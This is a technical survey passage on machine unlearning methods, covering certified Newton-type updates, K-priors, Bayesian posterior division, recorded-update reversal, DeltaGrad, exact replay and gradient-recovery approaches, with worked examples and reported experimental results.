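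The loss of a deep network can curve downward in some directions, and there the Newton step goes the wrong way. With a gradient of 1 and a curvature of −2, it moves the weight up by 0.5, which raises the loss. Adding 5 to the curvature turns this into a move down by 1/3. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a 2024 certified method by Zhang and colleagues that adds such a constant to the curvature in every direction. This damping also shortens steps that were already correct. In the three-point example, adding 5 to H_R would take the weight only to 1.039, just over halfway to 5/6. According to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), the 2024 guarantee also requires a smooth loss and knowledge of the lowest curvature at a unique best model.

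Other methods take several steps instead of one. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, save a checkpoint K steps before the end of a training run of T steps. To remove data, they return to the checkpoint, take K gradient steps on the retained data alone and add Gaussian noise. Only the first T − K steps then depend on the forget set, and the noise has to hide how far those steps could have moved the weights from the retraining path. The proof allows non-convex losses but assumes that each example's gradient is bounded, that gradients change at a rate of at most L, and that every training step uses the full dataset.

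When the forget set is a small share of the data, the required noise is proportional to

(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K

where η is again the learning rate. This reaches zero at K = T, which is full retraining, but it may fall very slowly before then. With ηL = 0.01 and T = 1,000, repeating half of the training reduces the noise by less than 1%, and repeating 90% of it reduces the noise by 37%.

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a network that classifies faces as male or female, after removing all photographs of some of the people. They trained in batches and, for the comparison with other methods, fixed the noise at a standard deviation of 0.01, so the theorem does not strictly cover the results. Repeating 74% of the training gave a membership-inference AUC of 53%, compared with 60% for ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set and 50% for retraining. But the network was worse than the retrained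 one at classifying new faces (an AUC of 95.3% against 98.4%), which suggests that general damage from the noise explains part of the apparent forgetting.

Koloskova and colleagues' method requires no assumptions about the loss. One version first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that their norm is at most C₀. It then fine-tunes on the retain set, limiting the size of each gradient and adding noise at every step. Shrinking limits how far apart the original and retrained models can be at the start, and the noise gradually hides the difference, while fine-tuning has to repair the damage to the model. The noise needed per step falls as the number of steps grows, but with the learning rate they suggest, the total variance of the added noise stays the same.

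Their guarantee compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy fine-tuning, rather than with an ordinary one, so it does not ensure that the final model performs well. Mu and Klabjan point out that training and unlearning could both return random weights from the same distribution and still satisfy the definition.

In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) tested several of these methods on images and Shakespeare's text. They divided a pool of data into batches, trained a model on a random half and then unlearned that half. An auditor who knew the starting weights and the order of the data had to guess from the unlearned model which batches had been used for training. The more often the auditor is right, the larger ε must be. For Rewind-to-Delete and a version of noisy fine-tuning, the audit implied only very small values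 of ε, consistent with their guarantees. For gradient ascent, ordinary fine-tuning and a Hessian-based method without a certificate, it often showed that ε was above 50. An ε of 50 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which provides no protection. The audit can disprove a guarantee but not confirm one, since a better auditor might extract more information from the same model.

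## Rebuilding past gradients from priors on weights and predictions

A Newton step replaces the retained data with a quadratic approximation of their loss, which may be wrong far from the original weights. The knowledge-adaptation prior (K-prior) of Khan and Swaroop instead penalizes changes to the original model's weights and predictions. In linear and logistic regression, the combined gradient of these penalties equals the gradient of the past training loss at every setting of the weights.

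### Why the two gradients are equal

The result holds for generalized linear models, a class that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. Such a model multiplies an input vector xᵢ by the weights to get a score, fᵢ(w) = xᵢ · w, and then applies a fixed function h to turn the score into a prediction. In linear regression h(f) is f itself. In logistic regression h is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which turns any score into a probability. With the usual loss for each model (squared error for linear regression, cross-entropy for logistic regression), the gradient for one example is always the input times the prediction error:

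xᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − yᵢ]

With a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on large weights, the gradient of the whole training loss L is

∇L(w) = Σ xᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − yᵢ] + λw

The K-prior copies the training loss with two changes. The original model's prediction, h(fᵢ(w*)), takes the place of each label yᵢ, and the penalty is centred on the original weights w* instead of zero:

K(w) = Σ ℓ(h(fᵢ(w*)), h(fᵢ(w))) + ½λ‖w − w*‖²

Here ℓ(target, prediction) is the same loss as before. The sum is the prediction-matching term, and the second part is the weight prior. Since only the targets and the centre have changed, the gradient is

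∇K(w) = Σ xᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − h(fᵢ(w*))] + λ(w − w*)

Adding and subtracting yᵢ inside each bracket splits this into two groups:

∇K(w) = {Σ xᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − yᵢ] + λw} − {Σ xᵢ [h(fᵢ(w*)) − yᵢ] + λw*}

The first group is ∇L(w). The second is ∇L(w*), which is zero because w* minimises the training loss. So ∇K(w) = ∇L(w). The labels do not appear in K and affect its gradient only through w*, which was trained on them.

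In the three-point example, the K-prior is

K(w) = ½(w − 9/7)² + ½(2w − 18/7)² + ½(w − 9/7)² + ½(w − 9/7)²

with one term each for A, B, C and the penalty. Its derivative is 7(w − 9/7), or 7w − 9, the same as for the original training loss.

The second group vanishes only if training reached the minimum. Suppose it stopped early, at w = 1.2, where the gradient is still −0.6. A K-prior built there has the derivative 7w − 8.4, and using it to remove C gives a weight of 0.733 instead of 0.833. The missing gradient is the same at every w, so an operator who recorded it at the end of training could correct the error by adding it back.

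### The removal objective

To remove an example k, Khan and Swaroop minimise the K-prior minus the loss on that example, with its true label:

K(w) − ℓₖ(w)

The gradient of this objective is ∇L(w) − ∇ℓₖ(w), which is the gradient of the loss on the retained data. It follows that if the K-prior includes every past input, the minimizer is exactly the retrained model (their Theorem 1). In the example, the derivative is (7w − 9) − (w − 4) = 6w − 5, which is zero at 5/6.

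Gradient ascent also subtracts the removed example's loss, and repeated ascent steps never settle. The K-prior prevents this because it still contains a term for the removed example, with the old prediction as the target. Together, the two terms for example k come to

[yₖ − h(fₖ(w*))] · fₖ(w) + constant

This is linear in w, so its gradient is constant, and for C it equals 19/7. The gradients of the prediction-matching terms for A and B oppose it and grow as the weight moves, until they cancel it at w = 5/6.

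The method is exact when every input is in memory, but it then has little practical use, because minimising K can take as long as retraining and the operator has to keep all the inputs. Any saving has to come from storing fewer inputs.

### Keeping only some of the inputs

If the memory leaves out some inputs, the reconstructed gradient differs from the true one by

e(w) = Σ xᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − h(fᵢ(w*))]

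where the sum runs over the omitted inputs. Omitting an input does no harm if the new model and the old one make the same prediction on it. In the three-point example, the predictions at every input change when C goes, so every omission causes an error.

| Inputs in memory | Curvature of the objective | New weight | Distance from 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 | 5/6 = 0.833 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 26/35 = 0.743 | 0.090 |
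| B | 4 | 17/28 = 0.607 | 0.226 |
| C | 1 | −10/7 = −1.429 | 2.262 |
| None | 0 | no minimum | – |

All five objectives have a gradient of 19/7 at the old weight. As the weight decreases, the gradient shrinks at a rate equal to the curvature, so the weight moves down by 19/7 divided by the curvature. Omitting inputs lowers the curvature and makes the weight overshoot. The original weight was 0.452 away from the retrained weight. Storing only B halves this error, while storing only C makes it five times as large.

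In the last row, only the weight penalty remains. Its curvature of 1 cancels the curvature of C's loss, so the objective has a constant slope of 19/7 and keeps falling as w decreases. This can happen with squared error because the loss on the removed example grows as fast as the penalty. Cross-entropy grows only linearly with the score, so in logistic regression even a plain weight penalty eventually stops the descent, though possibly far from the retrained model.

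The best inputs to keep are those whose predictions will change the most, but nobody knows which these are before the removal. Khan and Swaroop therefore approximate the error near the old weights:

e(w) ≈ [Σ xᵢ h′(fᵢ(w*)) xᵢᵀ] (w − w*)

where the sum again covers the omitted inputs and h′ is the derivative of h. The matrix in brackets is the curvature that the omitted inputs would have supplied. Choosing the memory to keep this matrix small in the important directions requires some linear algebra on the whole dataset. The cheaper rule that they use in their experiments is to keep the inputs with the largest h′(fᵢ(w*)), which takes one prediction per example. In logistic regression, h′ is p(1 − p), so the rule keeps the examples about which the original model was least certain.

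This rule ignores the size and direction of the inputs. In the three-point example, h′ is 1 for every point, so the rule ranks them equally, although B contributes four times as much curvature as A. The rule could also fill the memory with near-duplicates from one uncertain region.

The stored inputs can be invented rather than taken from the training data, because the K-prior needs no labels for them. In the example, a single invented input of √6 would replace all three points, since its square equals 1 + 4 + 1. Khan and Swaroop show that, in general, a perfect reconstruction needs as many invented inputs as the rank of the matrix of past inputs, which is at most the number of weights. However, each invented input needs its own multiplier, and calculating the multipliers takes all the past inputs. The result therefore gives a theoretical limit on how small the memory could be, but no practical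 way to build a memory that small.

### Weight priors as an approximation

Many methods for continual learning, in which a model has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, keep no past inputs and rely on a weight prior with curvature:

½(w − w*)ᵀ (G + λI) (w − w*)

Here I is the identity matrix and G is the sum Σ xᵢ h′(fᵢ(w*)) xᵢᵀ over all past inputs. Khan and Swaroop show that the K-prior reduces to this form if a linear estimate from w* replaces the change in each prediction. The estimate is exact for squared error. In the three-point example, this prior is (7/2)(w − 9/7)², and subtracting C's loss from it again gives 5/6. The plain penalty in the last row of the table failed because it lacked the 6 units of curvature from the data.

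The estimate can be poor in logistic regression. Suppose the original model gives an example a probability of 0.99, and the removal lowers this to 0.90. The score falls from 4.60 to 2.20, while h′ at the old weights is only 0.0099. The straight-line estimate of the change in probability is therefore 0.024, but the true change is 0.09. A weight prior would resist the change about a quarter as strongly as it should. A K-prior that had stored this input would use the actual predictions and resist by the right amount.

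Khan and Swaroop observed this effect when adding data. They trained a logistic regression to separate odd from even handwritten digits in the USPS dataset, without any 9s, and then added the 9s. At the retrained solution, the weight prior's curvatures were wrong for many examples, while the K-prior's were close to correct, and the K-prior was more accurate. Weight priors did relatively well when the new data resembled the old, as in a random split. The same should apply to removal, so a weight prior may be good enough for a random forget set but not for a whole category. The two priors also differ in storage, since one stored input in a linear model takes up only as much space as one row of the curvature matrix.

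The weight prior still helps when the memory is small. In an ablation on the USPS digits, Khan and Swaroop kept the prediction-matching term but centred the penalty on zero instead of w*, which always lowered accuracy.

### The leftover term in deep networks

In a generalized linear model, the gradient of the score fᵢ is the input xᵢ, which does not depend on the weights. In a deep network the gradient of the score, ∇fᵢ(w), changes as the weights change. The second group in the derivation then mixes gradients at the new weights with prediction errors at the old ones, and it no longer vanishes. Khan and Swaroop derive the leftover term, which one can rearrange to

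∇K(w) = ∇L(w) − Σ rᵢ [∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w*)]

where rᵢ = h(fᵢ(w*)) − yᵢ is the original model's error on example i. The reconstruction is therefore inexact even with every input in memory. The leftover is small if the original model fitted the data closely, or if the gradients of its scores have hardly changed.

A slight change to the three-point example shows this. If the model predicts w² times x, the gradient of the score is 2wx. With the same data and penalty, training gives w = 1.190, and retraining without C gives 0.949. Minimizing the K-prior with all three inputs, minus the loss on C, gives 0.961, which covers about 95% of the distance from the original weight to the retrained one. The remaining 5% comes entirely from the leftover term.

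Without the weight prior, the prediction-matching term in K-priors is ordinary distillation from the original model, and Khan and Swaroop show that the gradient of the distillation loss contains the same kind of leftover. They suggest that this leftover may help explain why distilled models sometimes outperform retrained ones, because it reduces the influence of examples that the teacher fitted badly. For unlearning, such an improvement would still make the model differ from the retrained one.

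### Experiments on removing data

Khan and Swaroop compared K-priors with retraining on all the retained data and with replay, which trains on the same small memory but uses the true labels. They tested removal on two datasets:

- **UCI Adult.** A logistic regression predicted people's income from 1,610 census records. They removed the 100 records with the largest h′, which are the ones nearest the boundary between the two classes. The K-prior stayed very close to retraining even when it stored only 2% of the past data, or about 32 records. They repeated this on ten random samples.
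- **USPS.** They removed every 8 from the 7,291 images used to train the odd-or-even classifier. With logistic regression, the K-prior needed 5% of the past data to keep its accuracy close to 90%, and replay needed 10%. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units gave similar results.

For the USPS network, they also counted how many single-example gradients each method computed before reaching a given accuracy. All methods started from random weights, and replay and the K-prior stored 10% of the past data.

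| Method | To reach 90% accuracy | To reach 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Replay | 108,000 | 340,000 |
| K-prior | 53,000 | 120,000 |

The K-prior reached 97% with one-fifteenth of the computation that retraining took. Replay was slower because a hard label such as "even" carries less information than the original model's probability.

These experiments measured only accuracy, which is weak evidence of unlearning because a classifier that has never seen an 8 may still classify it as even. Khan and Swaroop did not run membership inference attacks or measure the distance to the retrained weights. Theorem 1 guarantees a match for logistic regression with a full memory, but for small memories and for networks, the only evidence is the accuracy results.

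The results were weaker for a larger network. Khan and Swaroop trained a convolutional network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 images and then added the other 10%. The K-prior did better than replay but clearly worse than retraining, even with half of the past data in memory. Softening the old predictions with a temperature, a common distillation technique that spreads probability more evenly over the classes, narrowed the gap. They did not test removal on CIFAR-10. The leftover term would affect removal too, and subtracting a loss in the removal objective can destabilise training if the memory is too small to constrain the model.

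### Dividing the removed data out of a posterior

The same calculation has a Bayesian form. A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. It starts from a prior distribution and multiplies this by the likelihood, which is the probability that a model with weights w assigns to the observed data. After rescaling so that the total probability is 1, the result is the posterior. If each loss is a negative log-likelihood, the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and the original model w* is at its peak. Each example contributes one factor to the posterior (assuming the examples are independent given the weights), so removing data means dividing by its factor:

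p(w | retain set) ∝ p(w | all data) / p(forget set | w)

In the three-point example, the posterior is a bell curve with mean 9/7 and precision 7, where precision is one divided by the variance. Dividing by C's likelihood lowers the precision to 6 and moves the mean to 5/6, which gives exactly the posterior that A and B alone would produce.

*Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026) proves that division is the only rule that removes the data's contribution without losing other information or adding any, provided the quotient has a finite total and so can be a probability distribution. The paper also derives the rule from the requirement that removing two pieces of data in turn give the same result as removing them together. This settles the form of the rule but not its strength. If removing all the data must also restore the prior, each example has to be removed with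 the same weight it had in training. If the operator subtracted only half of C's loss, the mean would be 1.077. Practical methods often include an adjustable weight on forgetting, and any value other than the training weight changes the target.

### Variational Bayesian unlearning

Exact posteriors are out of reach for most models. Variational inference approximates them by choosing, from a manageable family such as bell curves, the distribution q with the smallest KL divergence to the true posterior. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, apply the same idea to removal. They look for the q that is closest to the posterior after retraining, and show that this is equivalent to minimising

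U(q) = E_q[log p(forget set | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w | all data))

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The two objectives differ only by a constant. The first term of U(q) makes the removed data less likely, and the second keeps q close to the original posterior. The second term resembles the penalties that other methods add to stop unlearning from ruining the model, but here it follows from the derivation.

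Nguyen and colleagues compare the models' distributions over weights, because comparing their predictions directly is usually too hard. They prove that the KL divergence between the weight distributions is always at least as large as the divergence between the resulting predictions.

In practice the operator has only an approximation to the original posterior, and U(q) can then fail badly. Some weights make the forget set extremely unlikely, so its likelihood, which U(q) divides by, is close to zero. The exact posterior contains the same tiny factor, so the two cancel, but an approximation may not shrink fast enough in those regions. It is also least accurate there, because variational inference trains on weights sampled from q and rarely draws any from regions where q is small.

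*Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (Rawat, Requeima and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one weight. The prior is proportional to exp(−w⁴ + 1.5w²), and two observations contribute exp(−(w + 1)²) and exp(−(w − 1)²). The exact posterior is proportional to exp(−w⁴ − 0.5w²). A Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve to the peak, keeps only exp(−0.5w²). Dividing this by either observation's factor leaves a function that grows like exp(0.5w²) and has an infinite integral. The dropped w⁴ term would have kept the integral finite. The plain weight penalty in the three-point example fails for a related reason, since its bell curve has precision 1 and removing C subtracts 1, which leaves zero.

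Nguyen and colleagues propose two remedies. The first treats the likelihood of the forget set as 1 wherever the approximate posterior is below some fraction c of its highest value, which switches off unlearning there. Setting c to 1 prevents any unlearning, while setting it to 0 removes the protection. The second reverses the order of the KL divergence, so that the calculation averages over weights drawn from the original approximate posterior and seldom includes the problematic regions where that posterior is low.

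They tested both on a cubic curve fitted to synthetic data. The removed points were clustered together, and the approximate posterior treated the four coefficients as independent, although they are not independent. The table gives the KL divergence from the result to the approximate posterior after retraining. Without unlearning, this divergence was 0.117.

| Fraction c | Minimising U(q) | Reversed KL divergence |
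|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.114 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0 | 266.68 | 0.016 |

Without protection, minimising U(q) left the model more than 2,000 times as far from the retrained model as doing nothing did. The reversed divergence did best with no protection. The failure of minimising U(q) depends on the likelihood of the removed data approaching zero. In another test, where that likelihood was never below 1, minimising U(q) without protection came close to the correct answer, even though the original posterior had two peaks and the approximation only one.

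A better approximation also helps. When Nguyen and colleagues removed 412 of 1,372 records from a logistic regression that detects forged banknotes, minimising U(q) with bell curves gave a useless model at small values of c. Minimising U(q) and minimising the reversed divergence both worked with normalizing flows, which can represent much more complicated distributions. The researchers also removed 100,000 of about two million flights from a Gaussian process model, a flexible type of regression. The divergence from the retrained model was 4,344 before unlearning, between about 1,900 and 2,600 after minimising U(q), and between 367 and 455 after minimising the reversed divergence.

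Their experiment with a neural network is less informative. They removed 10,000 random images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 pictures of clothes, but treated only the 650 weights in the last layer as uncertain and fixed the rest. The comparison model kept the same fixed weights, so the earlier layers of both models had learned from the removed images. After unlearning with the reversed divergence, the model agreed with the comparison model on 99.34% of test images and with the original model on 99.22%. That difference is 12 of the 10,000 test images, which mainly shows that removing random images from this dataset changes very little.

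In a harder case, Rawat and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on 300 points from a noisy sine wave, then removed the 200 in the middle. A network retrained without those points should be uncertain in the gap. The results of unlearning depended heavily on the settings, both with a Laplace approximation and with a variational one. With some settings, the variational version no longer fitted one of the two retained clusters. The researchers conclude that making the removed data as unlikely as possible may be too aggressive, and suggest making the model's predictions on it as uncertain as possible instead. That method would belong to the other family, which matches the model's outputs to a chosen reference distribution.

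### What posterior correction adds

The objective U(q) has a further flaw when the posterior is approximate: even a perfect minimisation would not generally reproduce retraining. Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, derives the missing part. An approximate posterior found by variational inference is a product of simple factors, one for each example and one for the prior:

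q_old(w) ∝ exp(−Σ ℓ̂ᵢ(w))

Each ℓ̂ᵢ is a simplified version of the true loss ℓᵢ. If q_old is a bell curve whose variance never changes, ℓ̂ᵢ is a straight line. If q_old has a full precision matrix, ℓ̂ᵢ is a quadratic, with a slope and curvature averaged over weights drawn from q_old. The approximate posterior after retraining without example k then minimises

E_q[−ℓₖ] + KL(q ‖ q_old) + Σ E_q[ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ]

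The first two terms are the objective of Nguyen and colleagues, with the approximate posterior in place of the exact one. The sum is the correction they omit. It covers the penalty on large weights and all the past examples, including the removed one.

For the removed example, the true loss ℓₖ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels and only −ℓ̂ₖ remains. Unlearning should therefore subtract the simplified loss ℓ̂ₖ, because q_old contains it instead of the true loss. For the retained examples, the correction adjusts for simplified losses that were accurate near the old weights but may be wrong near the new ones.

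The three-point example shows how the correction depends on the approximation. When q_old is the exact posterior, a bell curve with precision 7, ℓ̂ᵢ equals ℓᵢ because every loss is quadratic. The correction is therefore zero, and minimising the first two terms gives a mean of 5/6. If q_old is instead a bell curve with its precision fixed at 1, the objective has no minimum without a correction. Replacing C's true loss with its straight-line version gives a mean of −10/7, far from the correct value. Adding the corrections for A and B, which are their prediction-matching terms, brings the mean back to 5/6.

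Khan shows that, in this fixed-variance form, posterior correction has the same objective as the K-prior for generalized linear models if the loss at the average weight replaces the average loss. Ignoring the corrections gives a single gradient ascent step, and replacing them with quadratics gives a Newton step, both of which are methods from the previous section. An operator can therefore get closer to retraining by storing either more accurate curvature or past examples. A full precision matrix is impossible to store for a large network, so some correction must still be made using past data.

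For a neural network with a fixed-variance posterior, Khan splits the correction for each example into two parts:

ℓᵢ(w) − ℓ̂ᵢ(w) ≈ prediction matching + rᵢ [fᵢ(w) − fᵢˡⁱⁿ(w)]

Here fᵢˡⁱⁿ is the linear approximation of the score at the old weights. In deep networks, the K-prior leaves out the second part, whose gradient is the leftover term. This term matters most for examples that the original model fitted badly. Khan therefore proposes a memory with two parts. The first stores examples with large errors, along with their labels, so that the operator can use their true losses. The second stores other inputs only for matching predictions.

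Khan does not test this on unlearning and leaves open how to choose the memory. The best choice would minimise the corrections that future changes require, but those corrections depend on requests that have not yet arrived. People whose records are in the memory may also ask for removal. The operator would then have to delete the stored record too, leaving one fewer for reconstructing the gradient.

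## Reversing or rebuilding recorded training updates

Newton steps and K-priors start from the finished model and ignore how training reached it. This does no harm when the loss is strongly convex, because training converges to the same minimum whatever path it takes. In a deep network, the same data in a different order can produce a different model, and Yu and colleagues found that such models also unlearn differently. They fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets in sequence, varying only the position of the dataset that taught the models to decline unsafe requests. They then ran one pass of gradient ascent on the refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the model had learned the refusals first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last.

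They also prove that, for linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient ascent drives two models trained in different orders exponentially far apart, so at most one of them can stay close to a given retrained model. The result applies to methods that use only the forget set's gradients. An operator who recorded the training run has more information.

### Amnesiac unlearning

A trained model's weights are its starting weights plus the sum of all the updates made during training. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, propose recording each batch's update and the examples in the batch. To remove data, the operator subtracts every update whose batch contained a removed example:

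w_new = w* − Σ Δ_b

where Δ_b is the update from batch b and the sum runs over the affected batches. This also discards what the model learned from the other examples in those batches.

A second error would remain even if every batch held a single example. Suppose training takes one step each on A, C and B, in that order, starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty on large weights. The step on A adds 0.1, the step on C adds 0.39 and the step on B adds 0.204, for a final weight of 0.694. Subtracting C's update leaves 0.304. Retraining on A and B gives 0.46, because the step on B then starts from 0.1 instead of 0.49 and adds 0.36. C had already moved the weight toward B's target, which made B's recorded update too small. Graves and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

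Longer training can increase the error. C is an outlier that the model never fits, so its gradient never disappears and each pass adds another update to the total. If every step instead uses all three points and the penalty, subtracting C's share of the updates gives a weight of −1.61 after 10 steps and −4.33 after 20, far from the 5/6 that retraining without C gives. In a network that fits the removed examples closely, their gradients shrink and the total of their updates levels off.

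*Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) supplies the missing correction by tracking a removed example's effect through later updates. In the one-step-per-point example, C moved the weight by 0.39. The step on B has a curvature of 4, so it multiplies any earlier difference by 1 − 0.1 · 4 = 0.6. C's remaining effect is 0.39 · 0.6 = 0.234, and subtracting that from 0.694 gives exactly 0.46. With many weights, the factor becomes a matrix that depends on the Hessian of each later batch. The method uses only Hessian-vector products and never inverts the Hessian, so it does not need convexity to guarantee an inverse. But each example needs its own correction vector, with one entry per model weight.

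Graves and colleagues tested amnesiac unlearning on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a membership inference attack identified 97.5% of a chosen set of training examples before removal and none afterwards. They did not report the attack's result on a model retrained from scratch, where false positives might well have kept the rate above zero. Test accuracy held up when they reversed the updates from at most 1% of the batches but fell quickly beyond that, and the model then needed further training to recover.

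When 50,000 examples are shuffled into batches of 64, removing just eight random examples affects about 1% of the batches, which is already the limit. Larger batches reduce the number of examples that can be removed, and *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that the method does more damage to performance on retained data when batches are large.

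### DeltaGrad

Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, rerun the training without the removed examples but estimate most of the gradients instead of computing them. During the original run, the operator stores the weights w_t and the average gradient ∇F(w_t) at every step t. To remove r of the n examples, the new run starts from the same initial weights and proceeds as follows:

1. For an initial period, and every few steps after that, compute the gradient on the data exactly. Record how far the new weights v_t and their gradient are from the stored ones.
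2. At all other steps, estimate the gradient on the full data as ∇F(v_t) ≈ ∇F(w_t) + B_t(v_t − w_t). Here B_t approximates the Hessian, using the most recently recorded differences. This is a quasi-Newton method called L-BFGS.
3. Multiply the estimate by n, subtract the removed examples' gradients at v_t, divide by n − r and take an ordinary training step.

Most steps therefore require r new gradients instead of n − r. Each estimate is for the new weights, which avoids the main error in amnesiac unlearning. In the three-point example, the curvature is 7 everywhere, so a single recorded difference determines it, and the new run converges to 5/6.

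Wu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster than the removed share, r/n, as that share becomes small, whereas the original model's distance from the retrained one is roughly proportional to r/n. The proof assumes that every example's loss is strongly convex, which rules out deep networks. For training in batches, the bound has an extra term that falls only with the fourth root of the batch size, and the main experiments used batches of more than 10,000 examples.

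In logistic regression on four datasets, DeltaGrad was between 1.6 and 6.5 times as fast as retraining. With up to 1% of the data removed, its weights were within 0.0001 of the retrained ones. For a network with one hidden layer, Wu and colleagues used the estimates only where the loss appeared locally convex, and the speed-up fell to about 1.4 times. *CHEF* (2021) later reused DeltaGrad to update models after correcting uncertain labels.

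### Storing less than every update

Both methods store at least one number per weight for every training step. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Past* that, to their knowledge, nobody has applied amnesiac unlearning to a large language model. Later methods store far less. The table shows the estimated storage for a model with 7 billion weights after 100,000 training steps, at two bytes per number.

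| Method | What the operator stores | Approximate size | Work for a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac unlearning | Every update | 1,400 TB | Subtraction, then some fine-tuning |
| DeltaGrad | Weights and gradient at every step | 2,800 TB | A full rerun with mostly estimated gradients |
| Exact replay | Seeds, settings and example order, plus checkpoints | A few MB for the settings, at least 14 GB per checkpoint | Rerunning from before the first removed example |
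| Model State Arithmetic | One earlier checkpoint | 14 GB | Fine-tuning on the forget set |

Exact replay records the information needed to recompute each update instead of the update itself. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logs 32 bytes per small batch, including the random seed and the learning rate, and keeps a separate list of the examples used. To remove data, the operator goes back to a checkpoint from before the first removed example was used and repeats the run from there, giving the removed examples zero weight. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run of the same kind. The log and list took up 4.1 MB, compared with 11.1 GB for one checkpoint.

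The match depends on keeping every other example in its original position. Packing the remaining examples into new batches is an equally legitimate way to retrain, but it gave different weights on a smaller model. X tested only single-GPU training. The log also has to exist before anyone requests a removal.

Replay also saves little time unless the removed examples came late in training. If m examples are at random positions in a single pass over the data, the operator must repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run on average, which is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. Removing a random 5% of the data from the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

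Model State Arithmetic, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, avoids the rerun. The operator takes a checkpoint w₀ from before the model saw the forget set and fine-tunes it on the forget set to get w₁. The difference estimates what the forget set contributed:

w_new = w* − α(w₁ − w₀)

The operator has to choose α. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proposed a simpler version that uses a single gradient at the initial weights and a training penalty that keeps the weights from moving far. Both versions measure the forget set's effect at different weights from those the model had when it learned that data, so they are inexact for much the same reason as amnesiac unlearning.

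Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on facts about 200 fictional authors and then removed 10% of the authors. For each question about a removed author, GPT-4o judged which of several candidate answers was closest to the unlearned model's. It chose the retrained model's answer for 42% of the questions when w₀ was the last checkpoint before the authors appeared, and for 31% when w₀ came 3.5 trillion training tokens earlier. It chose that answer for 30% of the questions with negative preference optimisation, a more stable variant of gradient ascent, and for 14% before unlearning.

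The results on removing books were mixed. The retrained model had a membership inference score of 0.45, and Model State Arithmetic scored 0.37. Rezaei and colleagues count that as better because it is lower, but a combination of gradient ascent and training on retained data came closer to the retrained model's score, at 0.50. That combination did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the retained books.

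Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilled Datamodel with Reverse Gradient Matching*, compress the record by creating one synthetic image for each cluster of similar training examples. Fine-tuning on that image is meant to reverse the cluster's gradients. The match is rough, since reversing a handwritten-digit classifier's training this way lowered its accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained network.

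### Recover-to-Forget

*Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller gradient, which takes less computation, to estimate the gradient for the data to be removed. It uses no record of the original training.

The smaller gradient comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

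W′ = W + AB

If W is a d × d matrix, A is d × r and B is r × d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. Fine-tuning changes only A and B.

By the chain rule, if G is the loss gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for A is GBᵀ and the gradient for B is AᵀG. The LoRA gradient therefore contains only part of the information in G. For example, let W be a 2 × 2 matrix, A a column with entries 1 and 0, and B a row of zeros. The gradient for A is then zero and the gradient for B is the first row of G, so neither depends on the second row. Recovering the rest of G takes information from elsewhere.

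Recover-to-Forget gets this information from a proxy, a smaller model for which computing full gradients is affordable. The method has four steps:

1. On the proxy, compute both the LoRA gradient and the full gradient for about 1,000 examples. Train a decoder network to predict the second from the first by minimising the squared error.
2. Write several paraphrases of the prompt whose answer the target model should forget (five in the main experiments).
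3. Compute the target model's LoRA gradient for each paraphrase and average them.
4. Feed the average to the decoder and use its output as the full gradient for a single update of the target model's weights.

A K-prior rebuilds the past training gradient from the old model's predictions. Recover-to-Forget's decoder extrapolates from a measured part of the gradient, using patterns learned on another model, with no guarantee of accuracy. Recover-to-Forget also estimates a different gradient, one toward a label the operator chooses, such as a false answer or a less confident one. The result depends on that label, just as the result of matching a reference distribution depends on which distribution the operator chooses.

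Liu and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the target and a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model as the proxy. The table gives their results on RWKU, a benchmark for removing real-world facts. The relearning column shows how often the removed answer came back after brief fine-tuning on paraphrases.

| Method | Answer removed (%) | Other performance kept (%) | Answer relearned (%) | Seconds per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
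| LoRA gradient, one wording | 68.2 | 95.3 | 38.9 | 2.3 |
| LoRA gradient, several wordings | 74.9 | 94.8 | 30.3 | 2.5 |
| True full gradient, one wording | 84.7 | 91.1 | 21.4 | 5.8 |
| Recover-to-Forget | 89.3 | 95.7 | 18.3 | 2.9 |

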